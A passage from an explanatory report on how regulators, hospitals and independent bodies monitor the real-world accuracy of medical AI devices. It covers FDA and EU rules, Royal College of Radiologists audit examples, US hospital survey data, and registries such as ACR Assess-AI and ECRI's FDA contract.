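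Section 522 works for a specific question, such as whether a product misses more bleeds in older patients. Because the FDA has to issue and supervise every order, it is poorly suited to routine monitoring of 1,614 devices. Coleman and Pencina write that the agency has described its authority for such surveillance as limited and its resources as inadequate for a large expansion. Fifteen months is also a long time for a program that its developer may update twice a year.

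The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance for AI devices, issued in January 2025, comes closer to continuous monitoring. It recommends that developers who rely on monitoring to control a risk explain, when they apply for authorisation, how they will detect changes in performance, investigate the causes and inform users. FDA guidance does not bind developers, even when final. In September 2025 the agency asked the public which measures, data sources and warning signs developers should use to evaluate AI devices in practice, which suggests that it had not settled those questions.

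### What the laws leave open

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI in 2026 from the approval stage to the period when it is in use. The existing duties still leave developers a great deal of choice, as the table shows.

| | EU device law | Great Britain | United States, most 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
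| Surveillance plan | Required | Required | Only if the FDA requires one |
| Performance measure | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Threshold for action | Developer sets it | Developer sets it | Developer sets it |
| Periodic report | Yes | Yes | No general duty |

Two companies with similar bleed detectors could therefore monitor them very differently in Europe. One might measure sensitivity every quarter at ten hospitals and act if it fell below 85%, while the other might track complaints and act if they doubled. Notified bodies can object to a weak plan, but they have no common minimum for accuracy in use to judge it by. Reporting intervals do not set how often developers must measure sensitivity, so a developer can write a report every year without measuring it every year. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that developers should not make changes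 under a pre-agreed plan if they could not monitor the effects, but no rule defines how much monitoring is enough.

There are good reasons for some of this freedom. A minimum of 138 confirmed cases a year would be easy for a bleed detector with 200 customers and probably impossible for Eye2Gene. Sensitivity matters more for some products, and calibration for others. These differences make it unreasonable to set one number for every device, but each developer could still be required to disclose its measure, threshold and latest result.

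None of the three systems generally requires that disclosure. In the EU, the periodic reports go to notified bodies and regulators. Developers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out much AI software. The FDA lists section 522 studies and their progress on a public website, but few devices have one. A hospital choosing between two bleed detectors may have to ask each company for its surveillance results, and may not get them.

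### The 9% figure

The lack of published results also makes it hard to say how many developers monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The number appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. It found that the documents for 9.0% of the devices, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

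The usual wording makes this finding sound broader than it is. The 9% is weak evidence about how many developers monitor their devices, because a study is only one part of a surveillance plan, and a company can have a plan that its FDA summary never mentions. Any of the other 630 devices sold in the EU must by law have a plan. The count also stops in 2023, and the FDA's list has more than doubled since then, so the share today could be higher or lower. The 9% is much better evidence of how little a hospital can learn about monitoring from the FDA's public records.

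## What hospitals and other operators do

A hospital that cannot get a developer's surveillance results can still check the system on its own patients, because it has their diagnoses and can see how its staff use the output. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) explains how an imaging department can do this. It is guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for radiologists and clinical oncologists in the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory, although the first of its four steps overlaps with a legal duty.

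### The four steps

The hospital first names one person to take charge of monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

**Step 1 is an inventory.** Since October 2024, British radiation regulations have required providers to list any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. Each entry gives the company, the product, the current version and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and the current version. The College suggests also listing other medical AI, which would include software for MRI and ultrasound. Hospitals would benefit from recording the exact date of each update, because the year alone can't show whether a jump in false alarms in March followed an update in February.

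**Step 2 is to decide what to monitor.** The College groups the questions under people, process and product. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a program that detects brain bleeds.

| Area | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do all users use the tool as intended? | How long unflagged scans wait for a radiologist |
| Process | Does the tool analyse every relevant scan and return results promptly? | Head scans taken, compared with head scans analysed |
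| Product | Does the tool detect findings accurately? | False alarms and missed bleeds in an audit |

The process question is the easiest to answer. Counting an algorithm's runs would reveal a complete failure, such as when weekly runs of the Mayo Clinic algorithm fell to zero.

**Step 3 is to collect data.** Staff regularly check the AI's outputs against a reference standard, ideally a pathology result or the patient's final outcome. Otherwise, they use the radiologist's report or a later scan. They also track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, whether results differ between scanners, whether the patient mix has changed, and whether the AI leads to more follow-up scans and referrals. The developer should supply processing times and failure rates.

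**Step 4 is to act.** Staff report incidents through the hospital's own system and to the MHRA, whether or not the developer is involved. They discuss errors at the department's learning meetings and ask the developer about any change in performance. The College also keeps a registry of AI deployments, which hospitals can use to find others using the same product.

The guidance leaves each hospital to set its own audit frequency, sample size and alarm threshold, in proportion to the clinical risk and its workload.

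### An audit of pneumothorax detection

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for auditing a tool that looks for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. The audit starts in shadow mode, in which the AI analyses X-rays but clinicians cannot see its results, so the radiologists' reports stay independent of the AI. The hospital repeats the audit once the tool goes live.

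In the simple version, staff pull out every X-ray that the AI flagged and check whether the flag was right. This gives the PPV but reveals none of the AI's misses. In the fuller version, software searches all the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches them to the AI's results. Suppose a hospital did this for 5,000 X-rays:

| | Report mentions pneumothorax | Report does not |
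|---|---|---|
| AI flags the X-ray | 80 | 100 |
| AI does not flag it | 12 | 4,808 |

Experts re-read the 112 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagree. Suppose they confirm all 12 cases that the AI missed and find that 5 of its 100 extra flags were correct. The hospital then has 97 confirmed cases, of which the AI found 85. The AI's sensitivity is 88% and its PPV is 47%.

The College adds a measure that it calls the enhanced detection rate:

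enhanced detection rate = cases found by the AI but missed in the report / all confirmed cases

In this case it is 5 / 97, or about 5%. The AI could have added at most this much, and only if radiologists had seen and accepted all five correct flags. Because more than half of all flags were wrong, some radiologists would probably have dismissed one or two of the correct ones.

With this audit, experts re-read only 112 X-rays instead of 5,000, but it counts the 4,808 as healthy only because the AI and the report agree. If three of them showed a pneumothorax that both had missed, the true sensitivity would be 85%. Re-reading a random sample of the 4,808 would give a rough idea of how many cases both missed.

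In the live phase, staff also look at what emergency doctors wrote before the radiology report arrived. Those doctors often have to treat the patient before they see the report, so help that reaches only radiologists may come too late to matter. If emergency doctors recognise more cases than they did during shadow mode, the tool may be helping, though new staff or new training could produce the same result.

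In the College's example of an alarm, disagreement between the AI and clinicians rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The hospital would review the affected cases and watch the tool more closely until it understood the cause. How easily chance could produce such a rise depends on the number of cases in each audit. With 100 cases per audit, disagreements rise from 3 to 8, which could easily be chance. With 300, they rise from 9 to 24, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

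### A child outside the intended purpose

In another of the College's cases, which it labels hypothetical, the software makes no error. A busy emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is authorised only for adults, but children's scans go to the same list. The tool does not prioritise the scan of a child with a brain bleed. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will flag it. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later.

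An accuracy audit would probably have missed this problem, because the tool worked as intended on the adults it was designed for. The failure came under the "people" and "process" headings. Before the hospital had the tool, the radiographer would presumably have phoned the radiologist. A count of scans by patient age would have shown that children were on a list sorted by a tool designed for adults.

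In the example, the department keeps the tool for adults and changes its system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on staff remembering the tool's limits.

The Royal College of Radiologists notes that in 2022 American radiologists publicised a case in which an AI tool missed a bleed in a child's brain. It also cites a study that found it unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children. The College therefore tells hospitals to have the developer confirm in writing which patients and uses it has validated a product for.

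### Updates to scanners and software

The other two cases concern updates. One site was using a commercial AI tool for breast screening when its mammography system received a routine software upgrade. The share of women the AI recommended for recall then tripled to nearly half. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and both strongly affected the AI's results. A new threshold, calibrated for the upgraded images, brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level and kept sensitivity high.

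Nobody had changed the AI in this case, so a list of its version numbers would have shown nothing unusual. Hospitals also need to record updates to scanners and image-processing software. The AI's developer may not know about these updates, since another company often makes the scanner.

The second case was an update to the AI itself, which measures lung nodules on CT scans. Staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

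This comparison shows that the hospital could not treat the two versions as interchangeable, though it does not establish which was better. Doctors judge a nodule partly by whether it has grown since the last scan, so an update between two scans could make a nodule appear to have grown or hide real growth. Comparing versions needs no reference standard, so a hospital that keeps a few hundred old scans could run them through each new version before switching, if the developer gives it access in time.

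### Monitoring how clinicians use a tool

A radiologist who has seen an AI tool get 200 scans right may look less carefully at the next one. If that happens across a department, more of the tool's errors will reach patients even though its accuracy has not changed.

Hospitals can look for this in their computer records. They can measure review time, which is how long a clinician spends on a case before signing it off, and the override rate, which is the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject. A fall in either may mean that clinicians are checking less carefully, but it can also happen because they get faster with practice, the cases become easier, or a better tool gives them less to reject. The table shows how two different changes can produce almost the same fall in the override rate. In every row, clinicians wrongly reject 2% of the AI's correct outputs.

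| | AI outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that clinicians catch | Override rate | Errors that get through, out of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 9.8% | 2% |
| After a good update | 5% | 80% | 5.9% | 1% |
| After clinicians relax | 10% | 40% | 5.8% | 6% |

Override data can't distinguish between the two, but the hospital can do so with a modest amount of work. It can have experts re-read a random sample of cases in which clinicians accepted the AI's output, without seeing what the AI or the clinician concluded. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 2 errors after the good update and about 13 after the clinicians had become less careful.

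Review time is more useful if hospitals using triage software track it separately for flagged and unflagged scans. Radiologists should read unflagged scans as thoroughly as they did before the software was introduced, so a fall in review time for those scans is more worrying than a fall for flagged ones. Even then, review time measures only how long a scan was open, not how closely anyone looked at it.

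It is still unclear how well clinicians catch AI errors in practice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which human overseers missed wrong outputs or introduced errors and biases of their own, and write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. The prospective study of brain bleeds described earlier found almost the same accuracy with an AI tool as without it. This is some evidence that the tool did not make radiologists much less careful, but average accuracy does not show whether they became less careful as they got used to it.

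Many radiology departments still seem to be at an early stage of monitoring AI. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed six radiologists in the United States and ten in Europe, most of whose AI projects had not yet gone fully live. They usually monitored the AI by comparing its results with radiology reports by hand afterwards, which misses any error that the radiologist accepted.

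Gaube and colleagues argue that a hospital should assign oversight explicitly and at more than one level. In their example of a bleed detector, the radiologist corrects individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. All of them need time set aside for the work and the power to intervene, or they will be responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

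Clinicians also need to know where to report a problem. Siontis and colleagues want hospitals to make giving feedback part of the routine workflow. This may take some time in the United States. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, but a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer found that only 27% of clinicians know how their organisation is handling AI governance.

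### Legal duties in Europe

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, which the Act calls deployers. A hospital must:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that the input data suit the system's purpose, as far as the hospital controls them
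- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and stop using it and notify the developer and the authorities if it may put people at risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

The third duty could matter a lot for scanner upgrades like the one described above. The fourth is limited because the hospital monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention checking sensitivity, a hospital could probably comply without measuring it.

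These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26 for them until August 2028, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the hospitals that use them as well as the developers. If the EU later moves medical devices to Section B of the Act's list, Article 26 will not apply to them directly. That would arguably change more for hospitals than for developers, who would still have surveillance duties under device law.

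In England and Wales, the NHS standard DCB0160 already requires hospitals to manage clinical risk when they deploy and use health IT. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, last reviewed in January 2023, tells organisations to assess the effect of each update with the developer, and describes such monitoring as a legal requirement under the standard. It also warns them not to assume that the developer will bear all the liability if a patient is harmed, because this is unsettled. The Royal College of Radiologists adds that DCB0160 makes hospitals responsible for checking that the developer has a proper surveillance system, and suggests asking for the surveillance plan or a summary of it.

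### Voluntary standards in the United States

American hospitals rely more on private standards. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose partners include health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performed badly. Under the guidance, hospitals should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. It also recommends regular testing, a dashboard, and a process for reporting problems to management and the developer. Hospitals can buy monitoring from another company or get it from the developer, but they should discuss who will do it before they sign the contract.

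CHAI followed this with more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. Hospitals pay a fee that depends on their type and size. The programme certifies organisations and does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

The requirements are deliberately loose. In an interview with Healthcare Dive, two Joint Commission executives said that a hospital needs a registry of its AI products, a way to track changes to them, and continuing monitoring, but can decide what form these take. They had considered prescribing who should sit on the governing committee, but dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. When someone asked whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needed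 governance, the answer was that the hospital could decide.

In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The 18-hospital New Jersey system had used its own AI governance framework for four years, but the certification process took only three weeks. Although policies and records can be reviewed in that time, it is far too short to find out whether any of the system's AI tools is getting worse. A patient can reasonably take the certificate as a sign that somebody is responsible for monitoring, but not as evidence that a particular tool is accurate.

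### How many American hospitals check their models

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in a study summarised by the University of Minnesota. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients would fare. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients.

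A later analysis, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, gives slightly different figures for 2023 and adds those for 2024. The table shows what share of hospitals with models had checked all or most of them.

| Type of check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 45% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% |

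The questions about accuracy and bias did not specify when the hospital did the check, so a single test before launch would count. Only the last row is about performance in use. Including hospitals that monitored only some or a few of their models raises the figure in that row to 79%. Another 18% answered that they did not know.

The gap between rich and poor hospitals is large. Healthcare Dive reports that in Nong's study, hospitals with high operating margins, those in a larger health system and those that developed their own models were all more likely to check for accuracy and bias. The 2024 answers show the same pattern:

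| Hospitals that checked all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Belonging to a health system matters more than a hospital's size, perhaps because a small hospital in a system can use a central team. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models, compared with 86% of those in a system, so fewer patients are exposed to unchecked models than one might infer from the table.

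These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. The hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited took part. Nobody checked what they meant by "monitoring", which could be a monthly audit or one look at a dashboard.

The questions also concerned models in or launched from the electronic health record, so the answers are weak evidence about image analysis. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey and found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. It does not report how many hospitals evaluated those tools.

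### What monitoring costs a hospital

Stanford Health Care, an academic health system in California, has one of the better documented programmes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), it uses a set process for each AI system, from defining the problem to monitoring, and judges whether the model is fair, useful and reliable. Senior executives sponsor the work and sit on the committees. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of monitoring after launch.

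*Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that auditing two models for reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, a rare figure for the labour involved. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised the cost of care by 20%.

A hospital that audited 20 models once a year, at 57 or 58 hours per model, would need about 1,150 hours, or roughly two thirds of a full-time job. This estimate is rough because Stanford has unusual expertise and later audits should go faster than the first. That workload sounds manageable for a large hospital. The eight-to-ten-month duration is a bigger worry, because a developer could update the software before the audit was finished.

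Monitoring a single tool could take more time than the tool saves. If a program saved a radiologist one minute per scan in a hospital that took 3,000 relevant scans a year, it would save 50 hours a year, less than one Stanford audit took. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends lighter monitoring of low-risk tools so that the checks do not cancel out the time saved.

Hospitals may find it harder to get people with the right skills than to free up staff time. IHI, an American organisation that works on the quality of health care, describes hospitals that assign three people to each model: a clinician who knows how staff use it, a data scientist who can interpret its performance, and an IT specialist who looks after the systems behind it. A small independent hospital may not employ a data scientist, and IHI says most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively.

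Audits are also less cost-effective for small hospitals. Much of the work, such as extracting the data and agreeing on what counts as an error, takes about as long for 3,000 scans a year as for 30,000, so the smaller hospital pays up to ten times as much per patient. Its results are less precise because it sees fewer cases of disease.

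## Independent monitors

Developers and hospitals both have reasons to prefer good news about an AI system. A developer can lose customers or face a recall after a bad result. A hospital has paid for the system and trained staff to use it, and a published error rate could be cited in a lawsuit. These incentives can affect results even when everyone is honest. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were better than Michigan's partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which favoured its own product.

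Developers rarely learn patients' diagnoses, and a single hospital often has too few cases to judge how well a product works. An independent monitor could pool records from many hospitals and compare rival products.

Pooling data does not by itself make a monitor independent. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that twelve US health systems have joined with Aidoc, which makes bleed detection software, to improve diagnosis and share evidence. The health systems could supply plenty of cases, but Aidoc would have a stake in any finding about its own products.

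### What independence requires

An independent monitor should meet four conditions:

- its income does not depend on its verdict
- it can get the data it needs, including diagnoses and software versions, and the party under review does not choose the cases
- it can publish bad results without anyone's permission
- neither the organisation nor its staff gain or lose money when a product does well.

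A monitor with a secure income can still have a financial interest. A university team, for example, might have a government grant while its leader owns shares in a company that sells a rival product.

Access to data is probably the hardest condition to meet, because hospitals usually decide for themselves whether to take part. Suppose ten hospitals with equal numbers of bleeds use the same detector, which finds 90% of bleeds at eight of them and 70% at the other two. If those two don't take part, the monitor will report a sensitivity of 90% instead of 86%, and the two hospitals won't learn of the problem.

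Giving an independent monitor access need not expose a developer's code or a hospital's patient data. The Paragon Health Institute's proposal for repeating a developer's original tests would keep the code from hospitals and the patient data from developers. An outside monitor could work within the same limits, since it needs only the program's outputs and the diagnoses to measure accuracy.

### Regulators and certifying bodies

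The FDA has no financial interest in whether a device succeeds. Companies pay it to review their applications, but they owe the fee whether or not it authorises the device. It can demand companies' records and publish warnings. Its reputation is partly at stake, however, because a fault in a device may reflect badly on the decision to authorise it.

The FDA's main weakness in monitoring medical AI is a lack of data from hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the agency could not assess how AI models were performing after authorisation. People disagree about why. The FDA has described its legal authority for such surveillance as limited, but Representative Ami Bera and Kev Coleman of Paragon said at a public event that they saw no gap in its powers to regulate AI.

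In Britain, a commission that the MHRA set up in 2025 has recommended continuous monitoring of AI-enabled devices throughout their working life and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents. These are only recommendations, and somebody in the health service would still have to produce the data. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

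In the European Union, most AI-enabled devices are certified by notified bodies, which developers choose and pay. The Medical Device Regulation forbids linking assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. Even so, a strict notified body could lose customers to a more lenient one. Notified bodies normally audit a developer at least once a year, but they mostly examine the developer's records and processes. They do not routinely collect new patient data from hospitals, and they keep most of their findings confidential.

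### Registries

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, runs the best-documented registry for medical AI. It launched Assess-AI in November 2024 to show imaging facilities how their AI performs over time and in comparison with other sites, according to ACR (2024). ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain how it works:

1. Software installed at the hospital collects the AI's result, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics and details of the scan, such as the equipment and imaging protocol. The hospital removes identifying information, apart from the date of the scan, before sending the data.
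2. A language model reads the report and answers a question about it, such as whether the radiologist reports a brain bleed.
3. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result.
4. The hospital receives its rates of agreement and disagreement, alongside national figures and those of similar facilities. "Similar" can refer to region, type of facility, trauma level or whether the area is urban or rural.

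Staff can then investigate the disagreements locally. ACR (2026) lists twelve uses the registry supports, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures.

The comparison with other hospitals is the main advantage over a local audit. It can suggest where to look for the cause of a problem:

| Pattern in the registry | Likely place to look |
|---|---|
| Disagreement rises at one hospital only | Its scanners, patients or working habits |
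| It rises everywhere after a new software version | The update |
| It rises at many hospitals, but only with one scanner model | How the product handles that scanner's images |
| It is equally high everywhere from the start | The product itself, though every hospital will look average |

In the last case, the comparison could falsely reassure a hospital. A product that misses 30% of bleeds at every hospital will match its national benchmark, so hospitals also need to look at the miss rate itself.

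The ACR calls the extracted answer "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models can make mistakes. The registry also has the problems described earlier with using radiology reports as the answer.

Assess-AI's funding leaves it fairly independent, because no single site pays enough to have much influence over the results. Participating sites pay between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus a one-time $500 registration fee for new members of the ACR's registries. The ACR's interests are harder to judge, because it represents radiologists, whose reports are the standard for judging the AI. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, the long-term goal of Assess-AI is to influence legislation so that monitoring becomes more robust.

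A larger gap is that the ACR does not promise public results for each named product, which a hospital choosing between two bleed detectors would need. It describes reports for participating sites and says the registry can help developers improve their products.

Participation was low at first. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry, with dozens more signing contracts or joining. The ACR's published accounts so far describe the registry's design and functions but do not name any product in which a fault was found through the registry.

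The Royal College of Radiologists' registry records only which hospitals use which products, not how accurate those products are. It could help a department find out whether other hospitals have also seen a sudden rise in false alarms.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The most ambitious American plan involves ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology and investigates device problems. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real-world use.

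According to a summary by the physician Yusuf Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026), the contract comes from the FDA's device centre, and participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group. The table separates the plans from what had happened by early December.

| Part of the project | Plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital advisory group | US hospitals take part | Recruitment open until March 2027 |
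| Data | Analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use | No results announced |
| Public outputs | Interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports | None announced |

Accounts of the project's scale differ. Yesil describes a nationwide system that will monitor AI in real time. At a conference on 18 November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave a more modest account. He described a contract to help develop a way of evaluating devices in use, and said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build it (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He gave no contract value, timetable or hospital names. A method that works at a few volunteer hospitals would be useful, but it would fall far short of national surveillance of more than 1,600 devices.

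If the 12 months of data collection start only when recruitment ends, the data will not be complete until March 2028. Some products will probably have changed by then, so the reports will need to give results for each software version.

The choice of hospitals will matter as much as their number. Suppose three hospitals each see 60 patients a year with a particular disease. If all three use the same product, with a sensitivity of about 90%, a monitor can estimate that sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points from a year's data. If each uses a different product with similar sensitivity, the margin for each product will be almost 8 points, and adding hospitals that use still other products won't narrow it.

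ECRI has no product of its own among the devices it will evaluate, and the planned public reports would fill the gap that Assess-AI leaves. But the FDA, which authorised the devices, is funding ECRI's work on this project. ECRI also provides services to members, and its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* offers some material only to them. If its members include hospitals in the study, it may have to publish unwelcome findings about its own customers. The reports will be much more credible if the FDA cannot delay or edit them and the participating hospitals do not choose which cases to submit.

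### Commercial monitoring companies

A hospital that lacks a data scientist can pay a company to monitor its AI. One is Newton's Tree, whose software ran the FAMOS trial of two chest X-ray products. The software kept the images at the two NHS trusts that took part, which is a practical solution to the data access problem.

Luis and colleagues also measured how often the AI agreed with human readers at ten points over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, and they suggest the rise may reflect a change in how people relied on automation. Such a change is important to look for, but this study is weak evidence of it because the products ran on stored images to simulate deployment. Their outputs could have influenced the readers only if the readers had already seen similar results from an AI in routine use.

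A company like this has no direct stake in whether the X-ray product does well, but it gains if hospitals believe that AI often gets worse. In the MHRA's announcement, Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, welcomed the call for continuous monitoring and said that performance can change in routine use. The long-run studies described earlier support his point about performance, but they do not show that every hospital needs to buy monitoring. Hospitals also have reason to ask how the company sets its alarm limits, because raising more alarms may make its service look more valuable.

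Commercial monitors often cannot publish their findings freely. If the contract makes the results confidential, other hospitals may not learn about faults the monitor finds. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the right to share results with regulators and other users of the product. Companies that sell both AI products and monitoring have a more serious conflict of interest, because they may have to judge their own software or a competitor's.

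### Accreditation of hospitals' AI programmes

An accreditor checks whether a hospital has a sound process for managing AI. The American College of Radiology set out a plan for such accreditation in March 2025. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reports two reasons for the plan: products can perform differently in practice than in premarket tests, and accreditation has long been one of radiology's main ways of managing quality.

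The programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). It will assess governance, security, technical integration, staff training, tests of each product before use and continuous monitoring afterwards. Facilities will have to keep an inventory of their AI. The programme will also include some software that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device and that many other forms of oversight do not cover.

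The ACR already runs a less demanding recognition scheme called ARCH-AI. Radiology Business counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in that scheme when only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI. The counts may include some of the same organisations, but the difference suggests that signing up for recognition of good practice is easier than submitting results.

*Radiology AI Accreditation Targets Real-World Safety Gaps* (Yesil, 2026) points out that the new pilot is voluntary and that its initial standards rely heavily on figures that hospitals report themselves. An accreditor can be independent of a hospital and still have no independent evidence of how accurate the hospital's AI is. For example, a hospital might audit its bleed detector every quarter and investigate every alarm. That is a good sign, but the audits could still rely on radiology reports that repeat the AI's errors.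 The accreditor could reduce this risk by choosing a random sample of scans and having outside experts re-read them, though this would make accreditation slower and more expensive.

### The World Health Organization's recommendation

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments to require independent third parties to audit large multimodal models after release when they are deployed on a large scale. These models are a kind of generative AI that can handle several types of data, such as text and images. The WHO's guidance says the audits should be published and break down the effects by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

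Mandatory audits would stop developers from opting out, and mandatory publication would stop them from hiding bad results. But WHO guidance does not bind governments, and a country that followed it would still have to decide who pays the auditors and how they get patient data. The recommendation also would not cover some medical AI, such as a conventional program that only detects brain bleeds.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

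In 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test health AI on data from many health systems and help monitor it in use. A small hospital could then rely on a shared evaluation instead of paying for its own.

Critics, including some Republican members of Congress, objected mainly to who would run the laboratories. CHAI's members include large technology companies and leading academic hospitals, some of which develop AI themselves. A laboratory at such a hospital might have to test a start-up's product that competes with the hospital's own software or a commercial partner's. Critics also feared that the cost of testing would favour large companies, especially if regulators or buyers came to expect a laboratory's approval.

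CHAI replied that the laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and follow common standards. Disclosure would help buyers judge a result, but it would not remove the conflict. It would have been better to bar laboratories from evaluating any product in which their parent organisation has a stake, though this might have excluded some of the institutions with the best data and expertise.

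There is also the technical objection that a laboratory can test a product on data from many hospitals but cannot tell every other hospital how the product will perform there. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory to catch the same share of cases. Central tests could screen out poor products, but hospitals would still have to test locally.

CHAI moved partly towards this position. In 2025, Fierce Healthcare reported that the coalition was now calling the laboratories "quality assurance resources" and that some could help hospitals with fewer resources monitor AI after deployment. CHAI also planned to add monitoring results to a national registry of model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's training data, intended use and fairness. Eleven health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, were choosing common measures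 so that hospitals could compare results. CHAI would give developers a "stamp of approval" for filling in the card correctly, but this would not certify that the product works.

The critics largely won on compulsory approval. No federal rule requires a developer to use one of these laboratories, and the 2026 certification that the Joint Commission launched alongside CHAI's playbooks covers hospitals, not products. Small hospitals still have few places to get the independent evaluations that the laboratories were meant to provide.

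### Faults found so far

There appears to be no public case of a registry, safety organisation or monitoring company finding a fault in a medical AI product that both its developer and the hospitals using it had missed. The four drift signals in the FAMOS trial do not count, because nobody confirmed that either product had become less accurate. ECRI has warned about medical AI in several of its annual hazard lists since 2021, but only about general risks, such as imaging AI that represents some groups of patients poorly.

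The Michigan evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model is the closest example of an independent monitor finding a problem. The researchers were independent of Epic, had full access to their own patients' records and published a result far worse than the company's. But they worked at a hospital system that used the model, so strictly speaking an operator found the problem. The case still supports outside evaluation, because hundreds of other hospitals had the same model and none had published a comparable result.

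AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives more detail on the recall study mentioned at the beginning. Sixty of the 950 devices had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. These totals do not show who discovered each fault or whether an independent monitor would have found it sooner.

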